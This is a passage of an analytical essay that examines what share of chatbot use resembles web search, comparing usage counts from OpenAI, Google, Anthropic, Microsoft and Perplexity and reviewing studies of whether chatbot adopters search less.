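OpenAI has used another definition, which counts a question as search-like if ChatGPT searches the web to answer it. By that measure, ChatGPT's volume is about a fifth of Google's, according to Southern (2026), *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. This isn't a share of ChatGPT messages, so it doesn't belong in the table. The definition would also sort some requests oddly. It would exclude a question about Lincoln's successor if the model answered from its training, but include Simon Willison's request to upgrade a program, because the model searched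 before writing the code.

### What the sample leaves out

Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Leaving out business accounts makes ChatGPT look more like a search engine than it is. In the Signals figures that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, Seeking Information was 11.4% of work messages worldwide. If business accounts sent a quarter as many messages as consumer accounts, with that same 11.4%, including them would lower the overall share from 20% to (20 + 0.25 × 11.4) ÷ 1.25, or about 18%. The bias is therefore modest, unless business use is much larger than this or very different from the work people do on personal plans.

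Omitting Codex biases the count in the same direction, because people use coding agents to write and change programs. When a programmer who used to paste code into ChatGPT switches to Codex or another company's coding tool, those requests no longer count under Technical Help. Some of the fall from 13.5% to 4.6% may therefore reflect people moving to better tools for the same work, so it doesn't show that people have lost interest in using AI to program.

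OpenAI leaves out people who don't let it train on their messages, and the effect of this is harder to predict. People with confidential material have the most reason to opt out, and requests about a contract or a client's accounts are usually exploration or production, so leaving them out would inflate the search-like share. But someone asking about an embarrassing symptom may opt out too, and that is often a plain lookup. OpenAI also drops deleted accounts and users under 18. Leaving out teenagers' homework could shift the share either way, depending on whether they ask for an explanation or for the essay.

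Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a sample that doesn't depend on OpenAI. For the study, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, which a language model sorted into 28 subjects. Health and medicine came first, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. Because the categories are subjects rather than purposes, they can't confirm OpenAI's figures for Asking or Writing. They do suggest that the choice between the narrow and middle definitions matters, because health questions are common and OpenAI doesn't count them as Seeking Information. The sample has its own bias, since people who volunteer their chat histories may be less private than most.

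### Do people branch out with experience?

New users might use ChatGPT as a search engine at first and discover its other uses later. If so, a count that includes millions of newcomers would understate how much people eventually use it for other things.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to support this. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The company followed a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026 until the end of May, using a classifier to sort their messages into 53 kinds of task. Only accounts opened by the end of November had existed for six months by then, so the six-month figures come from the earliest part of the sample.

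The second figure is flawed because it is cumulative. OpenAI compared the number of kinds of task a person had *ever* tried with the number they tried in their first 28 days. The running total can't fall, and it will rise even for someone whose habits never change.

A user might do two things every month, such as looking up facts and editing emails, and ten others occasionally, each with a 10% chance of coming up in any given month. The expected number of different tasks this user has done is 3 after one month (2 + 10 × 0.1) and about 6.7 after six months (2 + 10 × (1 − 0.9⁶)). The total more than doubles, though the user's habits haven't changed. A better measure would compare the number of different tasks in the sixth month with the number in the first, after allowing for any extra messages.

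Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users more closely and found little change. They studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, from April to September 2024. To find people who were probably new, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They then sampled about 250 users for each number of days active, from one day up to fifty or more, to include enough heavy users to study. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They also used a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track use across the whole service.

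Use across the service changed quickly. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Requests to find a website, which Broder calls navigational searches, fell from 5.3% to 1.7%.

Most of the change across the service came from new users, who used Copilot differently from the people who had joined before them. Individual users changed little, although anyone who saw only those figures would probably conclude that people were learning to use the chatbot for more than search. Individual users' messages became 6 to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, while changes across the service were about three times as large. If anything, people went from trying things out to repeating what they already did. Those who became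 heavy users already had more complex and more professional tasks in their early conversations.

The two findings could both be true, because a person can send more messages, and occasionally try something new, without much change in the overall mix. The products and dates also differ. ChatGPT gained many more abilities between 2024 and 2026, and an established user may well take up a new one, such as making images. Hicke and Tomlinson have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether experience leads people who search with a chatbot to use it for other work, because they followed the same people over time.

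In the 2025 ChatGPT study, more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use took place within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so newcomers can't account for most of it. Individuals may have found more personal uses over time. A group's average could also have shifted without anyone finding new uses, if people who came for personal reasons stayed and sent more messages while those who came for work used ChatGPT less or left.

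## How the count changes with the product, the unit and the sample

In OpenAI's count of ChatGPT messages, between a fifth and a half resemble search, depending on the definition of search. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have published counts for their own products, mostly counting conversations rather than messages, and other researchers have counted tokens or asked people. Across these sources, the share of search-like use ranges from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds. People use the products differently, but part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted.

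### Google's count, with a search product in it

ATLAS contains 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Iscenko and colleagues sampled about five million from each of three products: the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Gemini API, which lets developers' own programs send requests to the model. They then weighted the results by each product's real volume.

The weighting matters because people use the products for different things. About 87% of conversations in the app and in AI Mode are unrelated to work, but 98.8% of API requests are for work. A simple average of the three would have put work at about 42% of use ((13 + 13 + 98.8) ÷ 3). Google's best-known figure, that over 86% of use is outside work, excludes the API.

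Even the 86% is uncertain, because it depends on a classifier that labels conversations as work or non-work. In a test on invented conversations, half of them about work, the classifier labelled 93.7% correctly. But most real conversations are not about work, so even a low error rate produces many false work labels. If the classifier errs equally often in both directions, a true work share of 8.2% would appear as 13.5%, the figure Google reports (0.937 × 8.2 + 0.063 × 91.8). The classifier may perform differently on real conversations, but the calculation suggests that work could be a smaller share of use than Google reports.

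Google sorted the other conversations by activity, using the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which a sample of Americans record everything they do in a day. That let the researchers compare what Americans ask about with how they spend their time.

| Activity | Share of conversations, worldwide | US conversations relative to time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% | about equal |
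| Education | 20.7% | 5.8 times |
| Household activities | 11% | about equal |
| Consumer purchases | 5.2% | nearly 3 times |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% | more than 7 times |
| Traveling | 2.7% | lower |

These categories are activities rather than purposes, so they can't show how many of the conversations were lookups.

Government services and civic obligations have the highest ratio, with a share of conversations almost twenty times their share of people's time. They can still be an uncommon use, because most people spend so little of the year on government business that even a small share of conversations produces a large ratio. For example, if government business took up 0.1% of people's time, 2% of conversations would produce a twentyfold ratio.

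The dates may also have raised the figure, since the two weeks included April 15, when US tax returns are due. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. But tax season can't explain most of the effect. According to Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, licenses, fines, fees and taxes together make up 40.1% of the government category. Without those conversations, the ratio would still be about twelve (0.6 × 20).

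Many questions about government business can probably be answered by an official page, such as one listing what you need to renew a license. Others depend on the details of someone's case. Iscenko and colleagues point out that about half of the conversations on the subject take place outside office hours, and suggest that AI in effect keeps the offices open around the clock. That is an advantage over a phone line or a counter, but government websites and Google were already available at night.

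### What people ask Google's AI to do at work

For work, ATLAS does classify purpose, using the five intents described earlier, and the results depend heavily on the type of task. Task Automation accounts for more than a quarter of conversations in routine cognitive work, which can be written down as rules. It accounts for under 10% in non-routine cognitive work, such as design or testing a hypothesis, which needs judgment that nobody can fully write down.

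Non-routine cognitive tasks make up about 65% of work interactions and routine ones about 21%. If the automation rate were 9% for non-routine tasks and 27% for routine ones, each type would contribute about six percentage points to the overall automation rate, even though non-routine tasks are about three times as common.

A low rate of automation doesn't mean that people are mostly searching. In non-routine cognitive work, the 90% or more that isn't automation is divided among drafting, reviewing, developing ideas and retrieving information, and a search engine can do only the last of these. For interpersonal tasks, such as dealing with a dispute between employees, use is spread across drafting, developing ideas and retrieving information.

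Manual work is the exception, because conversations about it are overwhelmingly requests for information or instruction. Axios' *Google* (2026) gives the examples of electricians looking for wiring diagrams and car mechanics looking for engine maps. A search engine could find both, although a mechanic who uploads a photograph of a worn part is asking for something else. Manual tasks account for only about 5% of work interactions, so they barely affect the overall count. The claim that a chatbot is a better search engine may be close to right for a mechanic, but it would be quite wrong for someone in marketing.

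The work figures also omit much of Google's business use. Axios reports that Google doesn't keep logs for Gemini Enterprise or Google Workspace, its products for organizations, and the researchers had no access to the content of paid API requests. Companies pay for an API largely to build it into their own software, so the missing requests are probably more automated than the ones Google counted. Anthropic's data also suggest that API use is more automated. In November 2025, its classifier labeled 75% of records from API customers as automation, compared with 45% of Claude.ai conversations, according to TechInformed. The two companies define automation differently, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with Google's 10%.

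### What AI Mode does to the totals

Counting AI Mode together with the Gemini app hardly changes the share of use that is for work, which is about 13% in both. It could greatly change the share of lookups, because people reach AI Mode from a search page. Suppose lookups make up 30% of conversations in the app and 70% in AI Mode. With equal traffic, the combined share is 50%. If AI Mode then grows to three times the size of the app, the combined share rises to 60%, even though the share within each product hasn't changed. These numbers are invented because Google hasn't published the purposes of non-work conversations for each product.

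Including AI Overviews, which ATLAS leaves out, would change the count even more. Google's AI would then look overwhelmingly like a search engine, mainly because the count would include Google searches.

One sampling rule works in the opposite direction. Google dropped queries of fewer than ten tokens, which give a classifier little information, but many plain lookups, such as "capital of Peru", are that short. Suppose 50 out of 100 requests are lookups and 20 of those are very short. Dropping the short ones would cut lookups from 50% to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If people type into AI Mode as they type into a search box, it would lose the most queries, so ATLAS may understate lookups in the product where they are most common.

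### Claude, Copilot and Perplexity

Anthropic's June 2026 report comes closest to separating answers from finished work, because its classifier labels the main output of each conversation. The figures cover Claude's chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a third of conversations mainly produced something conversational, such as an explanation or guidance, another third produced a written product, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work.

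Roughly a third of Claude conversations might resemble search under a wide definition. That third includes explanations of the user's own contract or code, which no web page could supply. But some of the reports may come from research the user would otherwise have done with a search engine.

Outputs differ greatly between work and personal conversations. At work, documents and reports were the most common output (20%), and explanations made up 9%. In personal conversations, explanations made up 25%, recommendations 22% and documents only 6%. A company with more personal users will therefore appear to offer something more like a search engine, even if its model is identical to another company's.

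The day of the week also changes the count, but less. Personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. If we treated all other use as work, explanations would rise only from about 15% of conversations to about 17%.

Anthropic's older division into augmentation and automation is much less helpful here, because augmentation includes both learning about a subject and going back and forth over a draft. Its share could stay the same while lookups doubled or disappeared. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, classified 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. By February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai was 53%, according to the trade site PPC Land.

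People use Microsoft's consumer and workplace chatbots for different things. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January to September 2025. Searching for information was the most common intent, ahead of getting advice, creating something, learning and technical support. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers M365 Copilot Chat, which people use at work alongside Microsoft's office software. Almost a quarter of its use was editing text, and only about 10% was asking general questions.

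Costa-Gomes and colleagues published rankings without percentages, and a ranking depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories. Their eleven categories separate creating from editing, and also separate searching, learning and shopping research. If searching were 20% of conversations, creating 15% and editing 10%, searching would rank first. Combining creating and editing would put them first with 25%, but combining searching with learning and shopping research as well could put information back on top.

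The count also changes with the device. On phones, eleven pairings of subject and intent entered the monthly top ten during the nine months, and nine of them were searches, on subjects such as health, money, news and food. The most common pairing every month was a search about health. On computers, editing and creating things for work were also among the most common pairings. A company whose users are mostly on phones will therefore tend to report more searching.

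An older Microsoft study shows that the count can also depend on whose part of the conversation is classified. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) matched about 100,000 random US conversations with Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024, to a list of 332 work activities. They classified each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is trying to repair equipment and the AI is explaining how.

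In 40% of conversations, the list of what the user was trying to do and the list of what the AI did had nothing in common. Users were most often trying to learn or communicate something, while the AI mostly provided and explained information. Classifying only the AI's side makes the chatbot look something like a reference service, even when the user is repairing a printer or preparing a lesson. The labels are also rough. The model agreed with human labelers at a kappa of 0.40, and the humans agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.51.

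Bing Copilot's connection to a search engine probably attracted people who wanted to look something up. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its conversations with those in WildChat. Among the least active users, creative writing and editing made up 3.5% of conversations on Copilot and 21.6% in WildChat. Travel made up 3.2% on Copilot and 0.6% in WildChat.

*ShareChat*, a dataset of conversations that users made public, offers the clearest contrast between products. Users were seeking information in 63% of conversations with Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, compared with 34% of those with ChatGPT. Both figures cover only conversations that people chose to share, which may not be typical. But the researchers used the same categories for both products, so the 29-point gap is better evidence than either figure alone.

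| Product | What was counted | Closest measure of search-like use |
|---|---|---|
| M365 Copilot Chat | Prompts at work | about 10%, general questions |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages | about 20%, Seeking Information |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Conversations | about 33%, explanations, advice and similar |
| ChatGPT | Conversations made public | 34%, seeking information |
| Perplexity | Conversations made public | 63%, seeking information |

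The two ChatGPT rows show why the table is not a reliable ranking of products. They describe the same chatbot, but one share is well above the other because the sample, the categories and the unit all differ.

### Messages, tokens and money

Most of these counts give a request for a train time the same weight as a request for a working program, though the program usually costs more, both for the company that pays for the computing and for a customer who pays by the token.

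Suppose four people share a house and have ten conversations with a chatbot in one day. Six are lookups with one message each, and everyone does at least one. Two people each have a letter edited, which takes four messages. One person plays a character in a story for 24 messages. Another gives a coding agent a task in two messages and leaves it to work.

Each lookup uses 1,000 tokens and each letter 7,000. The story uses more than its length suggests because the software sends the model the whole conversation each time the user replies. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the model processes 200 the first time, 400 the second and 4,800 the 24th and last, for a total of 60,000 (200 × (1 + 2 + … + 24)). The coding agent uses 320,000 tokens to read files, write code, run tests and read the results. It runs on a better model that costs $10 per million tokens, while everything else costs $1 per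 million. The total bill is $3.28, including $3.20 for the coding agent.

| | Lookup | Editing letters | Role-play | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who did it | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of conversations | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of messages | 15% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Share of tokens | 1.5% | 3.5% | 15% | 80% |
| Share of spending | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 97.6% |

Every row correctly describes the same day. Someone could say that everyone in the household uses AI as a search engine, that the household mainly uses it for role-play, or that nearly all the household's money goes on programming. The first row adds up to more than 100% because one person can do several things.

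Real token counts show the same pattern. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Role-play made up about half of the tokens processed by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Programming and role-play are each a small share of messages in OpenAI's count of ChatGPT use.

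The unit can't explain all of that difference, because OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers and the companies behind apps. They would probably send more programming requests than ChatGPT's users do, whichever unit we used. To isolate the effect of the unit, we need counts of both tokens and conversations from the same product.

In Anthropic's data on work conversations with Claude, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many. One app-building conversation therefore uses at least as many tokens as fifteen explanations. Explanations are 9% of work conversations, but if all the others used the median amount, explanations would account for only about 2% of tokens (0.09 × 0.2 ÷ (0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91)). The true share is probably lower, since a few very long conversations usually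 pull the average well above the median.

Message counts can also understate how much people produce. On Claude's chat product and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A writer who moved from chat to the agent and produced the same number of articles would send over 90% fewer messages about writing. The undercount will grow as people hand more work to agents.

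The choice of unit doesn't always matter this much. Iscenko and colleagues matched US work conversations with occupations and calculated the median earnings of those occupations. The figure was $82,919 when weighted by conversations and $86,157 when weighted by tokens. Both are far above the $62,252 for the whole workforce, so the finding that AI use is concentrated in better-paid jobs holds either way. The share of lookups changes much more with the unit because lookups are so short.

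None of these units measures value. Tokens come closer to what a request costs to answer, and spending shows what somebody was willing to pay, but both can badly misstate the value of an individual request. A coding agent can use a million tokens on a program that never works, while a short answer about two medicines that shouldn't be taken together could be worth a great deal. Spending on consumer chatbots also can't be divided between lookups and other uses, because free users pay nothing and subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they ask for.

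### Counting people instead of requests

A company's records are large, but they cover only its own products, and usually only some of the accounts. They can't show that someone writes with Claude, asks Gemini about recipes and uses ordinary Google Search for everything else. If many people divide their tasks like this, each company's records will misrepresent what people do with AI overall.

The Rutgers panel of Americans who shared their ChatGPT conversations doesn't depend on the company's choice of accounts, though it still covers only one chatbot. Its biases differ from those of company records, so a finding that appears in both, such as the prominence of health, is more credible. Health was the most common subject in the Rutgers panel, and in Microsoft's data it was the most common subject on phones at every hour of the day. In ATLAS, Americans' questions about looking after their own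 health were among the most over-represented compared with the time they spend on it.

Surveys can cover all the chatbots a person uses, and also people who use none. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, which found that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In a survey of 21 countries by Ipsos and Google, 62% of people had used generative AI in the previous year. But surveys count people, and counting requests gives very different results. In the Ipsos survey, 91% of AI users in Nigeria said they used it for help with work, as did 80% in India and 75% in Brazil. In ATLAS, only about 14% of conversations worldwide are for work. Both findings can be true, because someone who asks for help with work once a week and chats about football every evening counts as a work user in the survey, though most of their conversations are about football.

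The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* surveyed people in six countries. In the past week, 24% said they had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% a year earlier, and 21% said they had used it to create text, images or other media.

People in surveys name search so often partly because almost everyone has something to look up, while far fewer have a program to write. In the household above, lookup is by far the most common use when we count people, but it makes up only 15% of messages. Surveys also give occasional users the same weight as people who use a chatbot all day, though the two groups ask for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson found that programming made up 5.1% of conversations among the least active Copilot users and 8.9% among the most active, while travel made up 3.2% and 1.2%, respectively.

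The wording of the question probably adds to this. "Getting information" covers a train time, a comparison of mortgages and an hour of questions about a diagnosis, so anyone who does any of these will choose it. Surveys often split production into several answers, such as writing, making images and programming. People also describe their use from memory, and "I look things up" is an easy summary of a varied week. Some may be thinking of the AI Overviews at the top of their Google results, and so reporting their use of a search engine.

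## Whether people search less once they use a chatbot

If chatbots only replaced search engines, people who started using a chatbot should search less. If people use chatbots for other tasks, their searching might not change. It could also rise, because a chatbot's answer often gives people something new to look up.

### What people bring to each tool

In *The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks* (2024), Suri and colleagues compared Bing Copilot conversations with ordinary Bing searches. People brought more knowledge work and more complex tasks to the chatbot than to the search engine. This was early evidence that people used chatbots for exploration as well as lookup.

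For a newer study, *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) paid 308 Americans to install software that logged their browsing in Chrome, including the text of their searches and chatbot conversations. People sought information in about two-thirds of the conversations and asked for something new, such as a text or a program, in about a third. Of the informational conversations, about 60% were requests for an explanation, 24% were requests for a summary, and only 4.3% were plain factual questions, or about 3% of all conversations.

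Many explanations are lookups, though, and summarizing the user's own document is production. The classifier was also a crude combination of a small language model and keyword rules. One rule labeled anything beginning with "what is" as informational, which would include a request for rewording such as "What is a better way to word this?"

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, looked at the other websites a household visited in the fifteen minutes before and after using ChatGPT or Google search, because they couldn't see what people typed. ChatGPT sessions were 9 percentage points more likely than Google search sessions to occur around visits to reference sites, and 4 points more likely for software tools. Google searches occurred more often around visits to news, games or adult sites. These visits don't show what people asked ChatGPT to do, since someone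 with an encyclopedia open might want it to explain a word or write a whole essay.

### Comparing people who adopt at different times

Chatbot users searched more than other people even before they adopted chatbots, so simply comparing the two groups would misleadingly suggest that chatbots quadruple searching. In the data for *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025), future adopters made about 33 searches a week before they adopted, compared with an average of about 8 for the whole panel.

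Researchers therefore compare changes, using people who will adopt later as the comparison group. Economists call this staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one group starts using a chatbot in March and another in September:

| | Searches a week in February | Searches a week in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in March | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Will adopt in September | 30 | 28 | −2 |

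The March group's searches fell by 6 a week, but the September group's fell by 2 without a chatbot, perhaps because people spend less time at a computer in June. The estimated effect is the difference, 4 fewer searches a week. The March group searched more from the start, but this doesn't affect the estimate. Researchers repeat the calculation for each group of adopters and each week, then average the results by the number of weeks since adoption.

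The method assumes that without the chatbot both groups' searches would have changed by the same amount. Its main weakness is that people may start using a chatbot just when their needs change. Someone who starts looking for a job will search more and may try a chatbot in the same week. Her searches will fall again once she finds work, even if the chatbot replaced none of them. Researchers can check that the two groups' searches rose and fell together before adoption, but that won't reveal a change in needs that begins the same week someone starts using a chatbot.

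Another problem is that the three studies of adopters described below all date adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks with some chatbot use. Adopters therefore had to be at their computers in all three weeks, while some of the comparison group were on vacation. This makes searching appear to rise at adoption, as Padilla and colleagues acknowledge.

### More websites, and briefly more searches

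Gholami and colleagues based their main analysis of adoption on panel data from 2019 to 2024 from Comscore, a company that records the browsing of a large sample of Americans. They selected 4,394 desktop users who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared their browsing in the twelve weeks before and after. To allow for busy and quiet weeks, they adjusted for how often each person visited an email site.

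Searches rose around the time people started using a chatbot and then gradually declined, but by the end the estimates were too noisy to show the level at which searches settled. The number of different websites people visited also rose immediately, and that increase shrank but lasted through the twelve weeks.

The same people also searched more in the weeks when they used chatbots more. One chatbot visit in a week, compared with none, was associated with about 6.6 more searches and 2.4 more websites visited. Having a lot to find out in a given week would also produce this pattern, so Gholami and colleagues don't claim that the chatbot caused it.

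Of the 308 people with recording software, 187 used chatbots. The researchers divided their browsing into sessions, ending one whenever the person was inactive for more than 30 minutes. Only about 8% of chatbot users' sessions included a chatbot.

| Chatbot users' sessions | Average number of websites visited |
|---|---|
| Search engine and chatbot | 20.8 |
| Search engine only | 17.1 |
| Chatbot only | about 6 |
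| Neither | about 6 |

Sessions with only a chatbot were rare. When people switched tools and didn't go back, 60% of the switches were from search to the chatbot. Gholami and colleagues suggest that people often start with a search and finish the task in the chatbot, and conclude that chatbots currently complement search.

The session figures support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The typical search-only session lasted nearly two hours, and mixed sessions were longer still. If a person looks up a restaurant and has ChatGPT edit an unrelated letter in that time, it counts as a mixed session. Longer sessions are also more likely to include both tools and more websites. When the researchers compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for length, the gap between mixed and search-only sessions shrank from 3.7 websites to a little over 2.

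The sample was also unusual. Participants had to use Chrome on Windows, have shopped online recently and have no ad blocker, and most came through Facebook advertisements. Even so, these chatbot users had not abandoned search by 2025, since most of their sessions included a search engine.

### Fewer searches, after about five months

Padilla and colleagues studied an earlier part of the Comscore data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 2,041 households that adopted a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. In the first three weeks, searches rose by about 18 a week. From week 3 to week 19 there was no detectable change. From week 20, households made 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a fall of 21.7% from the average before adoption. The researchers think people gradually learned what a chatbot could do.

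The size of the fall is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from almost no change to a fall of about 43%.

Searches containing a question word fell by a third and searches of six or more words by 37%, as one would expect if people were taking their harder questions to a chatbot. Padilla and colleagues estimate that navigational searches, where someone types only the name of a website, fell by 30%, about as much as the others, but this estimate isn't precise enough to rule out zero. They say that navigational searches did not decline, which would make sense because chatbots in 2023 offered almost no links, but their data don't show this.

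The effect also varied greatly with the date of adoption. Searches fell by nearly 19 a week among households that adopted in about April and early May 2023, but didn't fall among those that adopted a few weeks earlier. Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to everyone in April. The later group's Google searches hardly changed, so nearly all of their decline must have been on Bing and Yahoo. Some of these people may have moved from Bing's search box to its chatbot, and others may have tried Bing for a while and then stopped using it.

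Padilla and colleagues argue that the delay makes a hidden cause unlikely, because such a cause would have to coincide with adoption and then have no effect for five months. A school term could roughly fit that pattern, since students were among the earliest users of ChatGPT, and a student who adopted it in January would have finished for the summer about 20 weeks later. The comparison with later adopters removes this effect only if the same share of them were students.

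Visits to learning management systems, the sites where teachers post assignments, fell by 37%. A chatbot can write the essay, but the student still has to go to the site to hand it in. Padilla and colleagues suggest that students took fewer practice quizzes or finished faster. The end of term would also explain the drop, so explanations of this kind are hard to dismiss.

### Why the two studies differ

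The definition of adoption doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies used the same three-week rule. The statistical model probably doesn't either. Gholami and colleagues used an older kind of regression, but Padilla and colleagues still found a decline when they tried it on their own data.

The most important difference between the studies is how long they followed people. Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12, but the decline in searching that Padilla and colleagues found began around week 20. In the weeks that both studies cover, both found a similar brief rise in searching that faded.

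The two studies also measured browsing differently. Gholami and colleagues counted different websites, while Padilla and colleagues counted how often a browser contacted them. Someone who used to open 100 pages on five small sites might now open 60 pages on eight. That person would be visiting more sites but generating less traffic, so each study could be right about what it measured.

Shi and colleagues found the early rise and the later fall in the same households. They followed 1,008 adopters in Comscore data from October 2024 to July 2025, by which time ChatGPT could search the web.

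| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing data on adopters | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| First weeks | 18.4 more searches a week | A rise | 8.8 more |
| Up to week 19 | No detectable change | Declining but noisy, to week 12 | 5.7 fewer |
| From week 20 | 7.1 fewer (22%) | Not covered | 13.8 fewer (39%) |

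The same pattern appeared in different households two years apart, so the decline is unlikely to be specific to 2023 or to Bing. The 39% figure is less certain than the pattern, because it comes almost entirely from only 366 households that adopted ChatGPT before February 5, 2025. Later adopters hadn't used it long enough to contribute much to the estimate.

Gholami and colleagues showed that people don't stop searching when they take up a chatbot, and Padilla and colleagues followed adopters long enough to see their searches decline. Neither result fits the idea that a chatbot is just a replacement for search. Even after the largest estimated decline, adopters were making about three-fifths as many searches as before.

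All three analyses of adopters cover only desktop computers. If people moved their quick lookups to a phone around the time they started using a chatbot, the data would show a decline in searches that chatbots didn't cause.

### A test that didn't depend on people's choices

Because people choose when to start using a chatbot, Shi and colleagues also studied a change whose timing users didn't choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT's web search. The researchers compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 households that used Gemini and had never used ChatGPT.

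ChatGPT use rose slightly, by about one extra session every eight or nine weeks. The estimated effect on ordinary searches was zero, though the data are compatible with an increase or decrease of nearly four searches a week.

The average may combine different results for lighter and heavier searchers. Households that had searched less than the median of 18.5 times a week made 3.7 fewer searches a week after the change, a fall of 36%, while those that had searched more showed no clear change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups searched for different things. The heavier searchers more often ended up on social media, and a chatbot can't replace watching a video or joining a discussion.

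The fall seems implausibly large. The lighter searchers had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week, so they made 34 fewer searches for every extra session, which is more than most conversations replace. Sessions they would have had anyway may have started to replace more searches, because ChatGPT's answers could now include current information, but that would have to account for nearly all of the fall.

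According to a July report in PPC Land, an earlier draft found that access to ChatGPT's search feature cut ordinary searches by 9.4% on average and by 17.0% after twenty weeks. Search Engine Journal says that draft compared households that gained access with similar ones that had not used ChatGPT or Claude. The November version compares them with Gemini users instead and finds no overall decline. Gemini users are probably the better comparison, because they had also chosen to use a chatbot, but the result depends on choices like this one.

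### What happened to the sites people used to visit

Programmers used to take their questions to Stack Overflow, where other programmers answer them. Among the 287 households in the Padilla study that used the site regularly, visits fell by about 69% from week 20, but the sample is too small to rule out no change at the usual 95% level. Separate work by Burtch and colleagues (2024), cited in the Padilla study, found that both visits and new questions at Stack Overflow declined after ChatGPT's release. Together, the two findings make a good case that chatbots replaced some of its use.

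Some of that use was probably plain lookup, since the site already had answers to common questions, though not to questions about a programmer's own code.

The same study found no significant effect on Wikipedia, but its estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 90% to a rise of about 70%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite more specific evidence from Lyu and colleagues, who compared Wikipedia articles with ChatGPT's answers on the same subjects. Among recently created, popular articles, those most similar to ChatGPT's answers lost more readers after ChatGPT launched than less similar ones did.

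Small websites seem to have lost more traffic than large ones. Padilla and colleagues found no decline in traffic to the 500 most visited sites, but a 26% drop for all the others combined. Small sites depend more on people finding them through search.

Chatbots replace few of the website visits lost when people search less. Shi and colleagues found that people followed a link to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. At those rates, 13.8 fewer Google searches a week would mean about four fewer that led to a website, and it would take about 80 ChatGPT sessions to make up the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, because people also use it for tasks that don't require a link, such as editing a letter.

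Gholami and colleagues appear to contradict this. They found that people visited another website within five minutes of 70% of chatbot queries, slightly more often than after a search. But they counted any visit in that time, even if someone had just gone to check the football scores. Shi and colleagues counted only visits that the browser's records traced to ChatGPT or Google. Their lower figures are the better guide to how many readers a chatbot sends to websites, although they leave out visits made by copying or typing an address.

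The evidence on news publishers is harder to interpret. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) reports that about 80% of top publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers in 2023, and that their visits then fell by about 23% compared with publishers that had not yet done so. If chatbots only took readers away, blocking their crawlers should not have reduced visits. But chatbots rarely linked to anything in 2023, so it is also hard to see how they could have sent publishers that many readers. Some of the lost visits may have come from the crawlers themselves.

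Publishers also depend on advertising, and Padilla and colleagues estimate that adopters saw 73% fewer of the advertisements the researchers could track. That seems too large, given that the same households' total web traffic didn't fall. A few households see far more advertisements than the rest, which can distort the average.

### Answers written inside the search page

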